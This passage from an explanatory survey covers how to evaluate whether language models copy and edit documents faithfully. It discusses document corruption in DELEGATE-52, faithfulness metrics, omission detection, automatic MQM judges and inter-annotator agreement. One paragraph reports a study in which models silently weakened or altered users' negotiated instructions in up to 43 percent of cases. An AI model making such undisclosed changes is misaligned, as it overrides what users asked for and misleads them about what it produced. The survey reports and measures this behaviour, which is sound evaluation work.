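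*Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, the Microsoft researchers' reply to public discussion of their work, describes the benchmark as a stress test of long workflows with little human checking. It says the benchmark doesn't measure overall ability, task success or user satisfaction. This description is fair, but the paper's headline result, that frontier models "corrupt an average of 25% of document content", is easy to mistake for a forecast of ordinary use. A person who asks for one correction to a short document faces a much smaller risk.

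### Tools that leave text in place

The most persuasive objection is that the models' main editing tool overwrote a whole file, whereas coding assistants usually have commands that replace or insert a single passage. The software developer Simon Willison pointed this out in the Hacker News discussion. He also noted that the models could run Python programs, which can make the same kind of replacement. GPT 5.4 used code for 45 percent of its edits, but GPT 4.1 did so for only 10 percent.

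The paper calls the toolset basic, and Microsoft adds that it doesn't represent production systems, which can reduce such errors with repeated checks and specialized tools. Neither gives DELEGATE-52 scores for such a system. The result is good evidence that access to tools doesn't guarantee better preservation, but weak evidence about how well tools designed to preserve text would work.

*Copy-as-Decode* (2026) tested search-and-replace commands built from the known correct edits, so the model's judgement played no part. The commands still produced exactly the right document in only 81 to 94 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. They failed when the search text occurred more than once, because the tool changed the first occurrence even if the edit belonged to a later one. A tool could instead reject search text that has several matches and require the model to supply a longer passage.

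Agents with editing tools can also accidentally damage parts of a document. In *DocOps*, they broke formulas, styles and bookmarks while making local edits. More often, they accepted a result that looked right without checking whether it met the task's requirements. One Hacker News commenter described a model that wrote a program to update the comment at the top of each source file. The program also changed every line ending. The code still meant the same thing, but a strict comparison would have marked every line as changed.

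A better harness probably helps with long documents. *When Do Agents Help?* (2026) had models match classical texts with their translations, which requires the output to reproduce the entire English text. A single direct request recovered 71.5 percent on whole documents, and as little as 49 percent on one. An agent that could divide the work and revise it did better. The study did not isolate the cause, but dividing the work also avoids the limit on output length, which one direct request reached.

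For tasks like splitting the ledger, the safest design would have the model assign each payment to a category and a program copy the entries. The model could still assign a payment to the wrong category, but it couldn't change an amount.

### Models since April 2026

The newest GPT model in the DELEGATE-52 paper is GPT 5.4, from March 2026, so the published scores are already old. GPT-4o scored 14.7 percent and GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5 percent, so later models would probably do better.

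More capable models aren't necessarily less likely to alter a user's instructions, however. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 business requests, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated, and counted how often each model weakened or changed the instructions without mentioning it. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 42.8 percent of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7 percent, compared with 13.8 percent for Gemini 4 Neon and 12.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol. Writing new text leaves a model more room for judgement than copying does, so these rates don't predict how often the same models would alter an existing document. But a parser could detect the equivalent fault in an edited contract, such as a payment period changed from 60 days to 30.

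## Faithfulness metrics and automatic judges

Laban and colleagues had to write a separate parser for each of 52 kinds of document. Most evaluators would rather use a ready-made *faithfulness metric*, an automatic score of how well a source supports the content of an output. Researchers developed these metrics mainly for summaries, translations and answers to questions, where the output is supposed to differ from the source. As a result, many can't detect omissions, and most are designed to ignore changes of wording that would be errors in an exact copy.

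### How the metrics work

The oldest metrics count the words or phrases that two texts share. ROUGE, developed for summaries, mainly measures how much of a reference text reappears in the output. BLEU, developed for machine translation, measures how much of the output appears in the reference and penalizes output that is too short. In a copy task, the source is the reference. However, shared words are a poor guide to meaning. If a model drops "not" from the leaflet's alcohol warning, every remaining word still occurs in the source.

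An *entailment model* judges whether one text follows from another. Given the source sentence "Do not take with alcohol", a good model would label "Avoid alcohol with this medicine" as entailed and "Do take with alcohol" as a contradiction. It would label "Always drink plenty of water" as neutral, because the source neither supports nor contradicts it.

Question-answering metrics also measure faithfulness, but indirectly. One model writes questions about the output, such as "How much should I take each day?", and another answers them from the source. If the source gives "5 mg" and the output gives "50 mg", the score falls.

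Other programs split the output into short claims and check each one against the source. The score depends on how the program splits the text. If the source supports the frequency but not the dose, "Take 50 mg daily" can count as one unsupported claim, or as one supported claim and one unsupported claim.

A *model judge* is a language model that receives the source, the output and instructions, and returns a score or a list of errors. If instructed, it can label errors by type and severity, as in MQM. Judges are the most flexible of these tools because the instructions can include the specification, but a judge may not compare the two texts line by line.

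### Support and coverage

Most of these metrics estimate one of two fractions, which are similar to precision and recall but compare meaning instead of exact text:

*Support* = output claims that the source supports ÷ all output claims

*Coverage* = required source claims that the output conveys ÷ all required source claims

In an exact copy task, every claim in the source is required. In a summary, somebody has to decide which claims matter. (Laban and colleagues used "coverage" for a plain count of elements, which doesn't check what the elements say.)

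The table applies both fractions to the 20-word leaflet passage. It counts each of the four sentences as one claim and assumes a checker that never makes a mistake.

| Change to the passage | Support | Coverage | Word comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| "5 mg" to "50 mg" | 75% | 75% | 1 substitution |
| "Do not take" to "Do take" | 75% | 75% | 1 omission |
| Sentence about water added | 80% | 100% | 5 words added |
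| Alcohol warning deleted | 100% | 75% | 5 words omitted |
| Warning reworded as "Avoid alcohol with this medicine" | 100% | 100% | Several edits |
| "clinc" to "clinic" | 100% | 100% | 1 substitution |
| Storage sentence copied twice | 100% | 100% | 4 words added |
| Storage sentence moved to the end | 100% | 100% | 4 words moved |

### Omissions that leave support at 100 percent

The case against using support to measure omissions is a short argument:

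1. A support metric checks only the claims in the output.
2. If a model omits a passage and copies the rest exactly, the source supports every claim in the output.
3. The output therefore scores 100 percent, whatever the omitted passage said.

A score that measures only whether the source supports each statement in the output does not detect omissions. For example, a copy of a patient's medication instructions might leave out the alcohol warning but still tell the patient to take 5 mg daily, store the medicine below 25 degrees and call the clinic if dizzy. The source supports all three instructions, so the copy scores three out of three even though it doesn't tell the patient to avoid alcohol.

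Premise 1 is true by definition, but premise 2 has exceptions because an omission can change the meaning of the words around it. Dropping "not" turns a supported claim into a contradicted one. In the office-assistant test by Wu and Wu, the model dropped the condition that an invoice be compliant, leaving a broader promise than the original. A careful support checker could catch both errors. The argument holds when the missing passage is self-contained, as paragraphs, list items and whole warnings often are. A list that stops after 271 of 500 numbers, as it did in gpt-oss-120b's best run, still has perfect support.

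BLEU's penalty for short outputs is a partial remedy. If the reference has *r* words and a shorter output has *c*, BLEU multiplies the score by

*e*<sup>1 − *r*/*c*</sup>.

Omitting the five-word warning shortens the passage from 20 words to 15, and the penalty lowers the passage's score by 28 percent. The same omission shortens the whole leaflet from 2,000 words to 1,995, which lowers the leaflet's score by about a quarter of one percent.

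A support metric doesn't detect omissions, so it can miss most of the errors. In the clinical notes that Asgari and colleagues studied, a perfect support metric would have found all 191 hallucinated sentences but none of the 1,712 omissions.

Tests of the metrics have the same limitation. Benchmarks for summaries or for answers based on retrieved documents often label each output sentence as supported or unsupported, because summaries and answers are supposed to leave out most of the source. A metric can match these labels perfectly even if it can't detect omissions.

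### Coverage and two-way entailment

Defenders of these metrics can reply that evaluators should measure coverage too. An entailment model can check both whether the source entails the output and whether the output entails the source. The shortened leaflet fails the second check because nothing in it implies "Do not take with alcohol". Evaluators can also measure coverage with question-answering metrics by drawing the questions from the source. "Can I take this with alcohol?" has an answer in the original leaflet but not in the copy.

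This reply refutes the argument in the case of the deleted warning, so anyone who has to use a faithfulness metric on copies should run it in both directions. But in the last four rows of the table, both fractions are 100 percent even though the copy differs from the source. These metrics are designed to accept paraphrases, so a better checker would accept the reworded warning even more reliably.

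A coverage check can also fail to detect an omission when the source repeats itself. Leaflets often print an important warning twice, once at the top and once under side effects. If a model drops the second copy, the first still entails it, so coverage stays at 100 percent. A reader who turns straight to the side effects would miss the warning.

Real checkers also make mistakes. Suppose an entailment model checks whether a copy conveys each of the leaflet's 400 sentences, and wrongly reports as missing 1 percent of the sentences the copy does convey. It would raise about four false alarms alongside the one real omission. The overall score would be about 98.75 percent, and an evaluator who saw only that score couldn't tell whether the lost points came from the missing alcohol warning or from the checker's mistakes.

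### Early tests on translations

Research on translation offers the longest record of programs that try to find additions and omissions. Vamvas and Sennrich (2022), in *As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary*, described a method called *contrastive conditioning*, which uses an ordinary translation model as a detector. If a German translation leaves out "after landing", it should be a more probable translation of the English sentence without those words than of the full sentence. The program therefore deletes one phrase at a time from the source and compares the scores. For a source *X* and a translation *Y* of *n* tokens, the score is the average log-probability of the tokens:

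score(*Y* | *X*) = (1 ÷ *n*) × Σ log *p*(*y*<sub>*i*</sub> | *X*, earlier tokens of *Y*)

If deleting a phrase raises the score, the program reports that phrase as omitted. To find additions, it swaps the two texts and uses a model that translates in the opposite direction.

Vamvas and Sennrich compared the program's reports with MQM annotations by professional translators. They counted a report as correct if any annotator had marked the same type of error anywhere in the sentence.

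| Translation direction | Additions: precision | Additions: recall | Omissions: precision | Omissions: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 4.0% | 15.0% | 22.3% | 18.8% |
| Chinese to English | 1.7% | 40.6% | 25.8% | 62.0% |

Most of the reports were false alarms by this measure, especially for additions. One reason is that the data contained few additions, so even a low false-alarm rate could produce more false alarms than there were real additions. The true precision is probably a little higher, since the program found some errors that all three annotators had overlooked. When language experts checked the exact words the program had highlighted, they confirmed 36 percent of the omissions in the English–German translations but only 2 percent of the additions. The researchers recommend the program as an aid for human editors, not as a replacement.

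ACES, a 2022 collection of test cases that Amrhein and colleagues made partly by removing phrases, sets an easier task. Each case pairs a good translation with a faulty one, and a metric passes if it scores the good one higher. It can pass without locating the error, or while giving both translations high scores. A later version, Span-ACES, also records where the error is. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, tested three language models on a cleaned version of Span-ACES with 1,407 cases. Mistral Large did best on accuracy errors, which include additions and omissions. Its F1 was 0.34 when it had to mark exactly the right words and 0.60 when it could include up to three extra tokens on either side.

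*HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) tested two-way entailment directly. Professional translators marked omissions and hallucinations (content unrelated to the source) in translations between nine pairs of languages, each in both directions. The translations came from NLLB, Meta's multilingual translation model. Because the model seldom made such errors, the researchers included many translations that looked suspicious. They then measured how often each detector ranked a worse translation below a better one.

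Two-way entailment detected omissions well in widely used languages such as German and Spanish, but performed close to chance in languages with little training data, such as Kashmiri and Yoruba. The best detector of omissions overall measured how much each source word had contributed to the translation model's output. If several words had contributed almost nothing, the translation had probably left them out. Evaluators can't use this method on closed models because it requires access to the model's internal calculations.

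The task is easier for an entailment model when both texts are in English, so these results probably understate how well it would check copies of English documents. They are more relevant to anyone who plans to check copies in a less common language with an off-the-shelf metric.

### AbsenceBench

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can detect omissions without any translation involved. The model receives a document and a copy with about 10 percent of the lines deleted, and must list the missing lines. The test has 4,302 cases of three kinds: poems of 100 to 1,000 lines, sequences of numbers, and proposed code changes from GitHub. The score is F1, so a model can't do well by returning the whole original.

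| Model | Average | Numbers | Poems | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 71.2% | 95.4% | 87.3% | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 69.6% | 96.0% | 72.7% | 40.0% |
| o3-mini | 60.7% | 78.1% | 65.0% | 38.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | 57.5% | 54.3% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 48.1% | 38.4% | 39.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 14.7% | 21.9% | 4.9% | 17.3% |

A simple program could solve the task in time proportional to the length of the text. Some models seem to have approached it by rewriting the document in their reasoning. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 5.7 times as many reasoning tokens as the document contained.

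#### Insertions and marked gaps

Fu and colleagues then tested whether three models could find lines inserted into poems and code changes, rather than lines deleted from them. On poems, all three found the inserted lines with an F1 of about 99.5 percent. On deleted lines, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning had scored 73.5 percent, Llama 4 Maverick 32.8 percent and GPT-4.1-mini 30.2 percent.

The comparison exaggerates how easily models detect additions, because the inserted lines came from *Harry Potter*. Even a reader who has never seen the original would notice a sentence about wizards in a nineteenth-century poem. The sentence added to the leaflet, "Always drink plenty of water", sounds like the rest of the leaflet, so a judge would have to compare the texts to notice it.

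The researchers suggest that omissions are hard because of attention, the mechanism by which a model links pieces of text in its prompt. A deleted line leaves no text to link to. To test this, they marked each deletion with the label "missing line". Claude's average score rose from 66.9 to 83.3 percent, GPT-4.1-mini's from 35.5 to 52.1, and Llama's from 40.2 to 62.1.

This is consistent with their explanation but doesn't establish it. The labels also show how many lines are missing and where, which would help any reader. Claude still scored only 65 percent on code changes with every gap marked, so something besides the lack of a marker must make those cases difficult.

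#### Sparse omissions

Models did worse when fewer lines were missing. This is a problem for using them as judges to check copies, since a good copy may be missing only one line in several hundred. Fu and colleagues think scattered deletions are harder because the model has to stop and find its place again after each one, whereas it can keep copying through a long gap.

Part of the effect may be arithmetic. Suppose a model finds every missing line but also wrongly lists five others. Its precision is 91 percent (50 of 55) if 50 lines are missing, but 50 percent (5 of 10) if five are missing, although it makes the same number of mistakes.

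#### Newer results

The models tested in *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* are well over a year old, and current ones would probably score much higher. The official leaderboard still had Gemini 2.5 Flash in first place in June 2026, so it doesn't show how current models perform.

Wizwand's *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)* (2026), a table on a site that collects benchmark results, lists a May 2026 entry for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is older than any Claude model in the original study. It scored 98.6 percent on poems and 100 percent on numbers, but only 44.7 percent on code changes. The entry's label, "PDF→code", suggests that the model wrote a program to do the comparison. If so, using a program made more difference than the choice of model. The scores may not be directly comparable with those in the original study, because the table gives few details of the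 method and "val" probably means that it used only part of the test.

### Automatic MQM annotation

A judge that produces MQM-style annotations has to find each error, mark the words affected and grade the severity. The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a competition for such systems, which covered 16 language pairs in 2025. Systems had to return the start and end of each error and label it minor or major (WMT, 2025). There was no critical level, so even a perfect system couldn't have marked a tenfold dosing error as worse than an ordinary major error.

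In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) gave a system full credit for each character it marked that a human annotator had also marked with the same severity, and half credit if the severities differed.

| System | Built on | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GemSpanEval | Gemma 3 27B, trained on past annotations | 27.7% | 10.9% | 13.5% |
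| xCOMET-XXL | A specialized evaluation model | 21.0% | 12.6% | 12.6% |
| AIP | OpenAI's reasoning models, with instructions and examples | 9.8% | 20.2% | 11.6% |
| AutoLQA | GPT-4o-mini, trained on past annotations | 15.6% | 9.7% | 9.1% |

The figures are averages over the language pairs. A second human annotator averaged 47.5 percent on the 14 pairs that had one, so ambiguity in the task doesn't fully explain the systems' low scores.

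#### Flaws in the scoring

Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026) showed in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* that part of the ranking depends on how the organizers counted. Counting characters gives long errors more weight, although MQM assigns severity without regard to length. In the leaflet, the added sentence about water has 29 characters and the wrong dose, "50", has two. A judge that marks only the sentence finds 94 percent of the erroneous characters (29 of 31) but only one of the two errors.

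Their alternative pairs each marked error with at most one error from the human annotation. It calculates the overlap for each pair and then averages over the errors, so an error covering only a dose counts as much as one covering a whole sentence. WMT (2026) adopted this method for its next round and added weights for severity.

Another problem is that averaging the scores of separate texts can favor judges that report few errors. In the MQM data that Perrella and colleagues used, between 19 and 77 percent of the translations had no errors, depending on the test set. A judge that reports no errors in such a text gets a perfect score for it. When the researchers randomly deleted some of the errors that their judges had found, the average score per text went up. One version of AutoLQA ranked first of 13 systems by that average but last when the researchers pooled the errors from all texts.

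The choice between averaging a judge's scores per copy and pooling errors across copies would matter even more for copying, since most of a strong model's copies are perfect. If 95 of 100 copies have no errors, a judge that always answers "no errors" averages 95 percent per copy, but it gets zero if it is scored on the share of all errors it finds.

Perrella and colleagues used their own method to rescore the two WMT25 language pairs that had MQM annotations, and added several newer models. Qwen3 235B came first with an F1 of 22.4 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came third with 19.9 percent. The models received only general instructions and no special training. On older test sets, the best of them matched human annotators in some Chinese translations but trailed the annotators by about 10 points in one German set.

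#### Omissions without a place to mark

Omissions are hard to mark in the output because they leave no words there, and no change in scoring can fix this. The AIP team worked around the problem by letting its models insert an empty tag where text was missing. The rules for WMT's 2026 round give omissions a separate field, which can be empty, "minor" or "major". A single field per segment can't record how many passages are missing or what they contained. If a model dropped both the alcohol warning and the storage instruction from one paragraph, the field would hold only the word "major". Huidrom and Belz keep that information by marking the missing words in the source.

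#### GPT-5.2 and professional annotators

Thellmann and colleagues obtained much higher agreement with a newer model. They wanted to know whether translation errors distort the multilingual tests used to compare language models. Professional translators annotated 225 test questions, 25 in each of nine languages, that the translation service DeepL had translated from English. The researchers then gave four language models the same list of error types and some worked examples, and also ran xCOMET-XXL.

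| Annotator | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Mistral Large | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| LLaMA-4 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

GPT-5.2's F1 ranged from 0.34 to 0.78 across languages. Its averages imply a precision of roughly 0.7, so most of what it marked matched a human annotation, but it missed more than half of the errors the translators had found. Missed errors are a greater concern than false alarms when someone will rely on the document.

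These scores aren't comparable with the WMT25 results, because the texts and the matching rule differed. Thellmann and colleagues counted two marked passages as a match if their overlap covered at least 80 percent of the shorter one. Under that rule, a judge that marks a whole sentence matches an annotator who marked one word in it. When the researchers compared individual characters instead, GPT-5.2 still came first, with an F1 of 0.48. Neither figure measures how well it detected additions or omissions alone, because the published scores combine all error types.

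GPT-5.2 is no longer a leading model. WMT listed GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash among the planned baselines for its 2026 round, and newer models will likely score better given recent progress. Still, a better judge of translation might remain a poor judge of copying if it learned to give higher scores to text that reads well.

### Unreliable labels

A judge's measured accuracy depends on the quality of the labels used to test it. In Thellmann and colleagues' data, each language had a single annotator, so when GPT-5.2 disagreed with the reference, either could be wrong. The original Span-ACES labels only the error that its designers inserted in each translation, so a judge loses points if it also finds a genuine error nearby. The 2026 version reduces this problem by moving each inserted error into a human translation, which is less likely to contain other errors.

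Faults in the source cause another kind of disagreement. One of the English test questions had "terrestrial plants" where the context called for "terrestrial planets", and the German translation faithfully reproduced the error. An annotator who marks this as a translation error is blaming the translator for a fault in the original. About 14 percent of the passages that Mistral Large marked overlapped with faults in the source, compared with 8 percent for the human annotators and 6 percent for GPT-5.2.

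A judge with this tendency would penalize a faithful copy that keeps the misprint "clinc", as MQM's spelling checks do. Clear instructions should reduce the problem. To measure what remains, an evaluator can give the judge perfect copies of texts with misprints and count the errors it reports, since all of them are false alarms.

Labels for copying tests can be much more reliable than any of these, because a researcher can take a correct copy, delete a warning or change a dose, and know exactly what is wrong. Fu and colleagues did this with deleted lines. But the artificial errors should resemble real ones, or the test will have the same weakness as the *Harry Potter* insertions.

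### Judges after an exact comparison

When the source text is available and the task is exact copying, a comparison program lists every difference, so none of these metrics can detect a change that the program misses. ROUGE and BLEU are the least useful here because they reduce the same comparison to a single number without listing the differences.

Results from WMT25 also suggest that complex judges are not necessarily better than simple metrics when a good reference exists. In a separate task on scoring individual passages of translation, simple metrics that compare the output with a human translation took the top three places, and all the large language models ranked lower. One of the three metrics only counts shared sequences of characters. Lavie and colleagues found this result surprising and say it needs further analysis. They also found that the simple metrics were less accurate when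 the human translations were poor. A copy task has an ideal reference if the output is compared with the source itself, rather than with something like the faulty text layer in the DAISY Consortium's test.

Entailment models and judges are more useful for questions that a word comparison cannot answer. A judge can propose a severity for each change or assess whether the change corrected an error in the source. If the specification allows rewording, an entailment model can distinguish "Avoid alcohol with this medicine" from "Do take with alcohol", whereas a word comparison reports both as edits. Support metrics remain useful for summaries and explanations, which cannot be compared exactly with the source. For a scanned page with no reliable text, a judge that can read the image may be the only automatic check, in which case the errors it misses go unnoticed.

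An evaluator who uses a judge on copies should give it a list of the differences, each with the surrounding sentences, instead of two complete documents. For the deleted warning, the entry would quote "Do not take with alcohol" and state that the output has nothing in its place. The judge then doesn't have to notice the gap, which was the hard part of AbsenceBench. Models did better in that test when gaps were marked, which suggests that the list would help, although AbsenceBench tested whether models could find missing lines, not whether they could grade them. GPT 5.4 agreed only modestly with the parsers in DELEGATE-52, which is a reason to check the grades by hand, at least for numbers, names and negations. If the judge grades the missing warning as minor, a person can still see it on the list and correct the grade.

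## Agreement among human annotators

When a model judge and a person grade a change differently, evaluators usually trust the person, but people also disagree with each other. One annotator might grade the leaflet's added sentence about water as major and another as critical. *Inter-annotator agreement* is how consistently independent annotators give the same labels to the same text. It is low for MQM, even among professional translators, partly because marking a translation involves judgements that checking a copy doesn't require.

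### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

*Percent agreement* is the share of items that two annotators label the same way. It can mislead when errors are rare. Suppose that annotators A and B read a copy of the leaflet's 400 sentences without software and decide whether each sentence contains an error. Each marks five sentences, but only one sentence is on both lists.

| | B marks an error | B marks none | Total |
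|---|---|---|---|
| A marks an error | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| A marks none | 4 | 391 | 395 |
| Total | 5 | 395 | 400 |

Two annotators agree on 392 of 400 sentences, or 98 percent. But if each had marked five sentences at random, they would still agree on about 97.5 percent, because both would leave nearly every sentence unmarked.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by measuring how far agreement exceeds chance:

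κ = (*P*<sub>o</sub> − *P*<sub>e</sub>) ÷ (1 − *P*<sub>e</sub>)

*P*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement. *P*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Here it is (5 ÷ 400)² + (395 ÷ 400)², or 0.9753, so

κ = (0.98 − 0.9753) ÷ (1 − 0.9753) = 0.19.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the annotators had each marked half the sentences and still disagreed about only eight, kappa would be 0.96.

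Kappa's sensitivity to how common errors are is useful in the leaflet example. The annotators agreed on only one of the nine sentences that at least one of them marked, and the low kappa reflects this. The 98 percent agreement comes mostly from sentences with nothing wrong in them. However, kappa is unstable when there are so few errors. If the annotators had two marked sentences in common instead of one, it would double to 0.39.

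### Measures for spans and scores

*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement instead of agreement:

α = 1 − *D*<sub>o</sub> ÷ *D*<sub>e</sub>

*D*<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement and *D*<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected by chance. For the leaflet, alpha is also 0.19. Unlike Cohen's kappa, alpha works with more than two annotators and with missing labels. It can also treat severity levels as ordered, so that a disagreement between "minor" and "critical" counts more than one between "minor" and "major".

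MQM annotators highlight whatever stretch of text they consider wrong instead of labeling ready-made sentences. A version of alpha for free spans treats the text as a continuous line that each annotator divides into marked and unmarked stretches, and it measures disagreement by the length of text they marked differently. If one annotator highlights an extra word, alpha falls only slightly.

*Character F1*, which WMT25 used to score automatic judges, can also measure agreement between two annotators. It is twice the number of characters that both marked, divided by the sum of the numbers that each marked, with half credit where they chose different severities. Suppose one annotator highlights "50" in the leaflet and the other highlights "Take 50 mg daily." They marked 2 and 17 characters, with 2 in common, so character F1 is 4 ÷ 19, or 0.21, even though both found the tenfold dose.

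*Pairwise ranking agreement* converts each annotator's marks on two translations of the same source into penalty scores, ignoring where the errors are. Two annotators agree if their scores rank the same translation as better or if both score the translations as tied. This measure would overstate agreement on copies. If 95 percent of a model's copies are perfect, about 90 percent of all pairs consist of two perfect copies. Annotators who mark nothing in a perfect copy would agree on all those pairs, even if they never agreed about an error.

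If a study reports only one agreement statistic, its annotators can look careless or reliable depending on which one it chose. *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (2024) reports two for the same MQM annotations. For one set of English–German translations, kappa over whole segments (one or a few sentences) was 0.21 and alpha over spans was 0.46. For a set of Russian–English translations, kappa was 0.34 and alpha was 0.88.

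### Early studies of MQM

In *Assessing Inter-Annotator Agreement for Translation Error Annotation* (2014), Lommel, Popović and Burchardt had three to five professional translators mark errors in 150 sentences for each of four language pairs. Kappa, calculated word by word, ranged from 0.18 to 0.36 and averaged 0.30. They write that most annotation tasks require at least 0.85. In the Spanish–English sentences, one annotator found 98 errors and another found 255.

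Annotators disagreed for several reasons. They often saw the same fault but highlighted different words. When a Spanish translation had "había sido" (had been) instead of "había ido" (had gone), one annotator marked only "sido", while another marked both words. Annotators also chose different labels for the same fault, particularly between mistranslation and terminology, and some had different opinions about what was acceptable.

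Annotators can give similar overall scores while marking different errors. In the trial described in *The Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Framework*, two certified translators gave the same student translation scores of 66.9 and 58.3 percent, but they didn't always identify the same types of error. Nine novices averaged 61.6 percent on that translation, close to the experts' average, though their individual scores varied more. Most of the novices applied the scheme consistently, but some were consistently harsher than others.

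The much larger study *Experts, Errors, and Context* found a similar pattern in 2021. It used six professional translators for each of two language pairs, with three annotating each segment. Every annotator's average penalty was within about a quarter of the group's average for English–German and within 30 percent for Chinese–English. The researchers estimated that ranking translation systems reliably takes about 950 annotated segments per system in English–German and about 3,700 in Chinese–English. Averaging over that many segments evens out individual differences enough to decide which system is better, but it can't establish whether a single copy is correct, such as whether a patient's leaflet gives the right dose.

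### MQM re-annotation

Some disagreement comes from oversight. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, studied this by having professional translators review existing MQM annotations, which they could delete, change or add to. The news translations came from the WMT 2023 competition and covered 247 Chinese segments, each with 16 English translations, and 100 English segments, each with 13 German translations.

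Three translators annotated every segment. One then rechecked their own annotations, and the other two rechecked each other's. Two of the three also checked annotations made by two automatic systems, one based on GPT-4 and the other on Gemini 1.0 Pro. The researchers didn't tell the translators where any of the annotations came from.

| Annotations rechecked | Kept | Changed | Deleted | New errors added |
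|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own, Chinese–English | 81.3% | 7.8% | 10.9% | 30.1% |
| Own, English–German | 83.4% | 6.4% | 10.2% | 41.0% |
| Another translator's, Chinese–English | 61.9% | 12.8% | 25.3% | 59.2% |
| Another translator's, English–German | 67.3% | 11.7% | 20.9% | 54.6% |
| Automatic, Chinese–English | 48.0% | 23.3% | 28.7% | 173.8% |
| Automatic, English–German | 47.5% | 27.6% | 24.9% | 202.1% |

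All the percentages are relative to the number of errors already marked. People who rechecked their own work marked 30 and 41 percent more errors. Some may have changed their minds about borderline cases, but many of the additions were probably errors they had missed the first time. The additions to the automatic annotations were so large because those systems had marked far fewer errors than the translators, who found 2.7 times as many in their first pass.

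Rechecking also brought the translators closer together:

| Annotations compared | Character F1, Chinese–English | Character F1, English–German | Ranking agreement, Chinese–English | Ranking agreement, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two single annotations | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Two rechecked annotations | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

In the second row, nobody worked on both annotations, so accepting a colleague's marks could not have raised the score. Riley and colleagues conclude that rechecking improves quality. This is plausible, but annotators who mark more text also overlap more often by chance, and character F1 does not correct for that. The F1 score also stayed below 0.4, so rechecking removed only a small part of the disagreement.

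#### Planted false errors

A person who rechecks annotations may trust them too much. To test this, Riley and colleagues added false error marks to one document in each language pair. Each mark covered one or two words that none of the three translators had marked, and labelled them as a major error.

| What the translators did with the false marks | Chinese–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|
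| Deleted them | 82.3% | 70.8% |
| Changed them | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| Left them unchanged | 12.8% | 24.8% |

The median translator left 9 percent of the false marks unchanged in Chinese–English and 14 percent in English–German, while the researchers had expected almost nobody to leave one in place. A few translators account for many of the unchanged marks, including one English–German translator who left 79 percent. Some of the marks may also have fallen on real errors that all three translators had missed.

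False marks show whether people accept errors that aren't there. A test of copying also needs real changes planted in the text to measure how many errors people overlook.

### Marking omissions

An omission leaves no words in the output to highlight, which makes it harder to record than other errors. Klubička, Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena (2018), in *Quantitative Fine-Grained Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems*, had two annotators mark errors in 300 Croatian translations of English sentences. These are some of their kappas, which measure whether the annotators found the same type of error in the same sentence:

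| Type of error | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Any error at all | 0.64 |
| Mistranslation | 0.53 |
| Addition | 0.47 |
| Omission | 0.37 |
| Spelling | 0.00 |

Annotators agreed less on omissions than on additions overall, but not in the output of the most modern of the three translation systems, where kappa was 0.37 for omissions and 0.33 for additions. To include omissions in their error rates, the researchers counted each one as a single missing word, or "phantom token", so a missing clause counted the same as a missing "the".

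In languages with spaces between words, an annotator can highlight the space where the missing word belongs. Chinese and Japanese don't have such spaces, so the guidelines in Silva, Buchicchio and colleagues (2024), *Data-driven Asian Adapted MQM Typology and Automation in Translation Quality Workflows*, have the annotator mark the whole unit immediately after the gap. If the missing piece belongs to a particular word, as a Japanese grammatical particle does, the annotator marks that word instead.

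The guidelines came with a new list of error types for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. One sentence translated into Chinese lacked a classifier, a small word that goes between a number and a noun. Under the company's general scheme, one annotator had called this an omitted determiner and the other had chosen a catch-all label. Under the new scheme, both chose "omitted classifier".

Overall agreement didn't improve, however. Kappa rose from 0.46 to 0.52 for simplified Chinese but fell from 0.63 to 0.53 for Japanese, and it barely changed for Korean and traditional Chinese. Each language had only two annotators, one of them not a native speaker. In Korean, one annotator marked 713 errors and the other 159. The study also changed many error types at once, so it's impossible to tell from the kappas whether the rule for omissions helped.

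A more direct solution is to mark the missing words in the source. *Experts, Errors, and Context* allowed this, and Dale and colleagues marked all the omissions in HalOmi this way. In *Towards Fine-Grained Information* (2023), annotators had to score at least 95 percent on a 100-example exam before they could label omissions in the source. When another professional relabelled a tenth of the data without seeing the earlier labels, the two sets of labels matched at a rate of 0.97. That rate isn't corrected for chance, so it isn't comparable with a kappa of 0.37, but it suggests that trained people can mark omissions consistently when they know where to mark them.

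In a copy, a comparison program can locate the missing words by itself, even in a language without spaces.

### The argument that low agreement is inherent

In their 2024 account of MQM scoring, Lommel and colleagues argue that low agreement on short passages is "inherent in language itself" and not the fault of annotators. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A text expresses an intended meaning, which readers have to infer and can never know for certain.
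2. Readers with different backgrounds infer different meanings, and ordinary language is ambiguous enough to allow this.
3. Competent annotators will therefore disagree about whether a sentence contains an error, what type it is and how serious it is.

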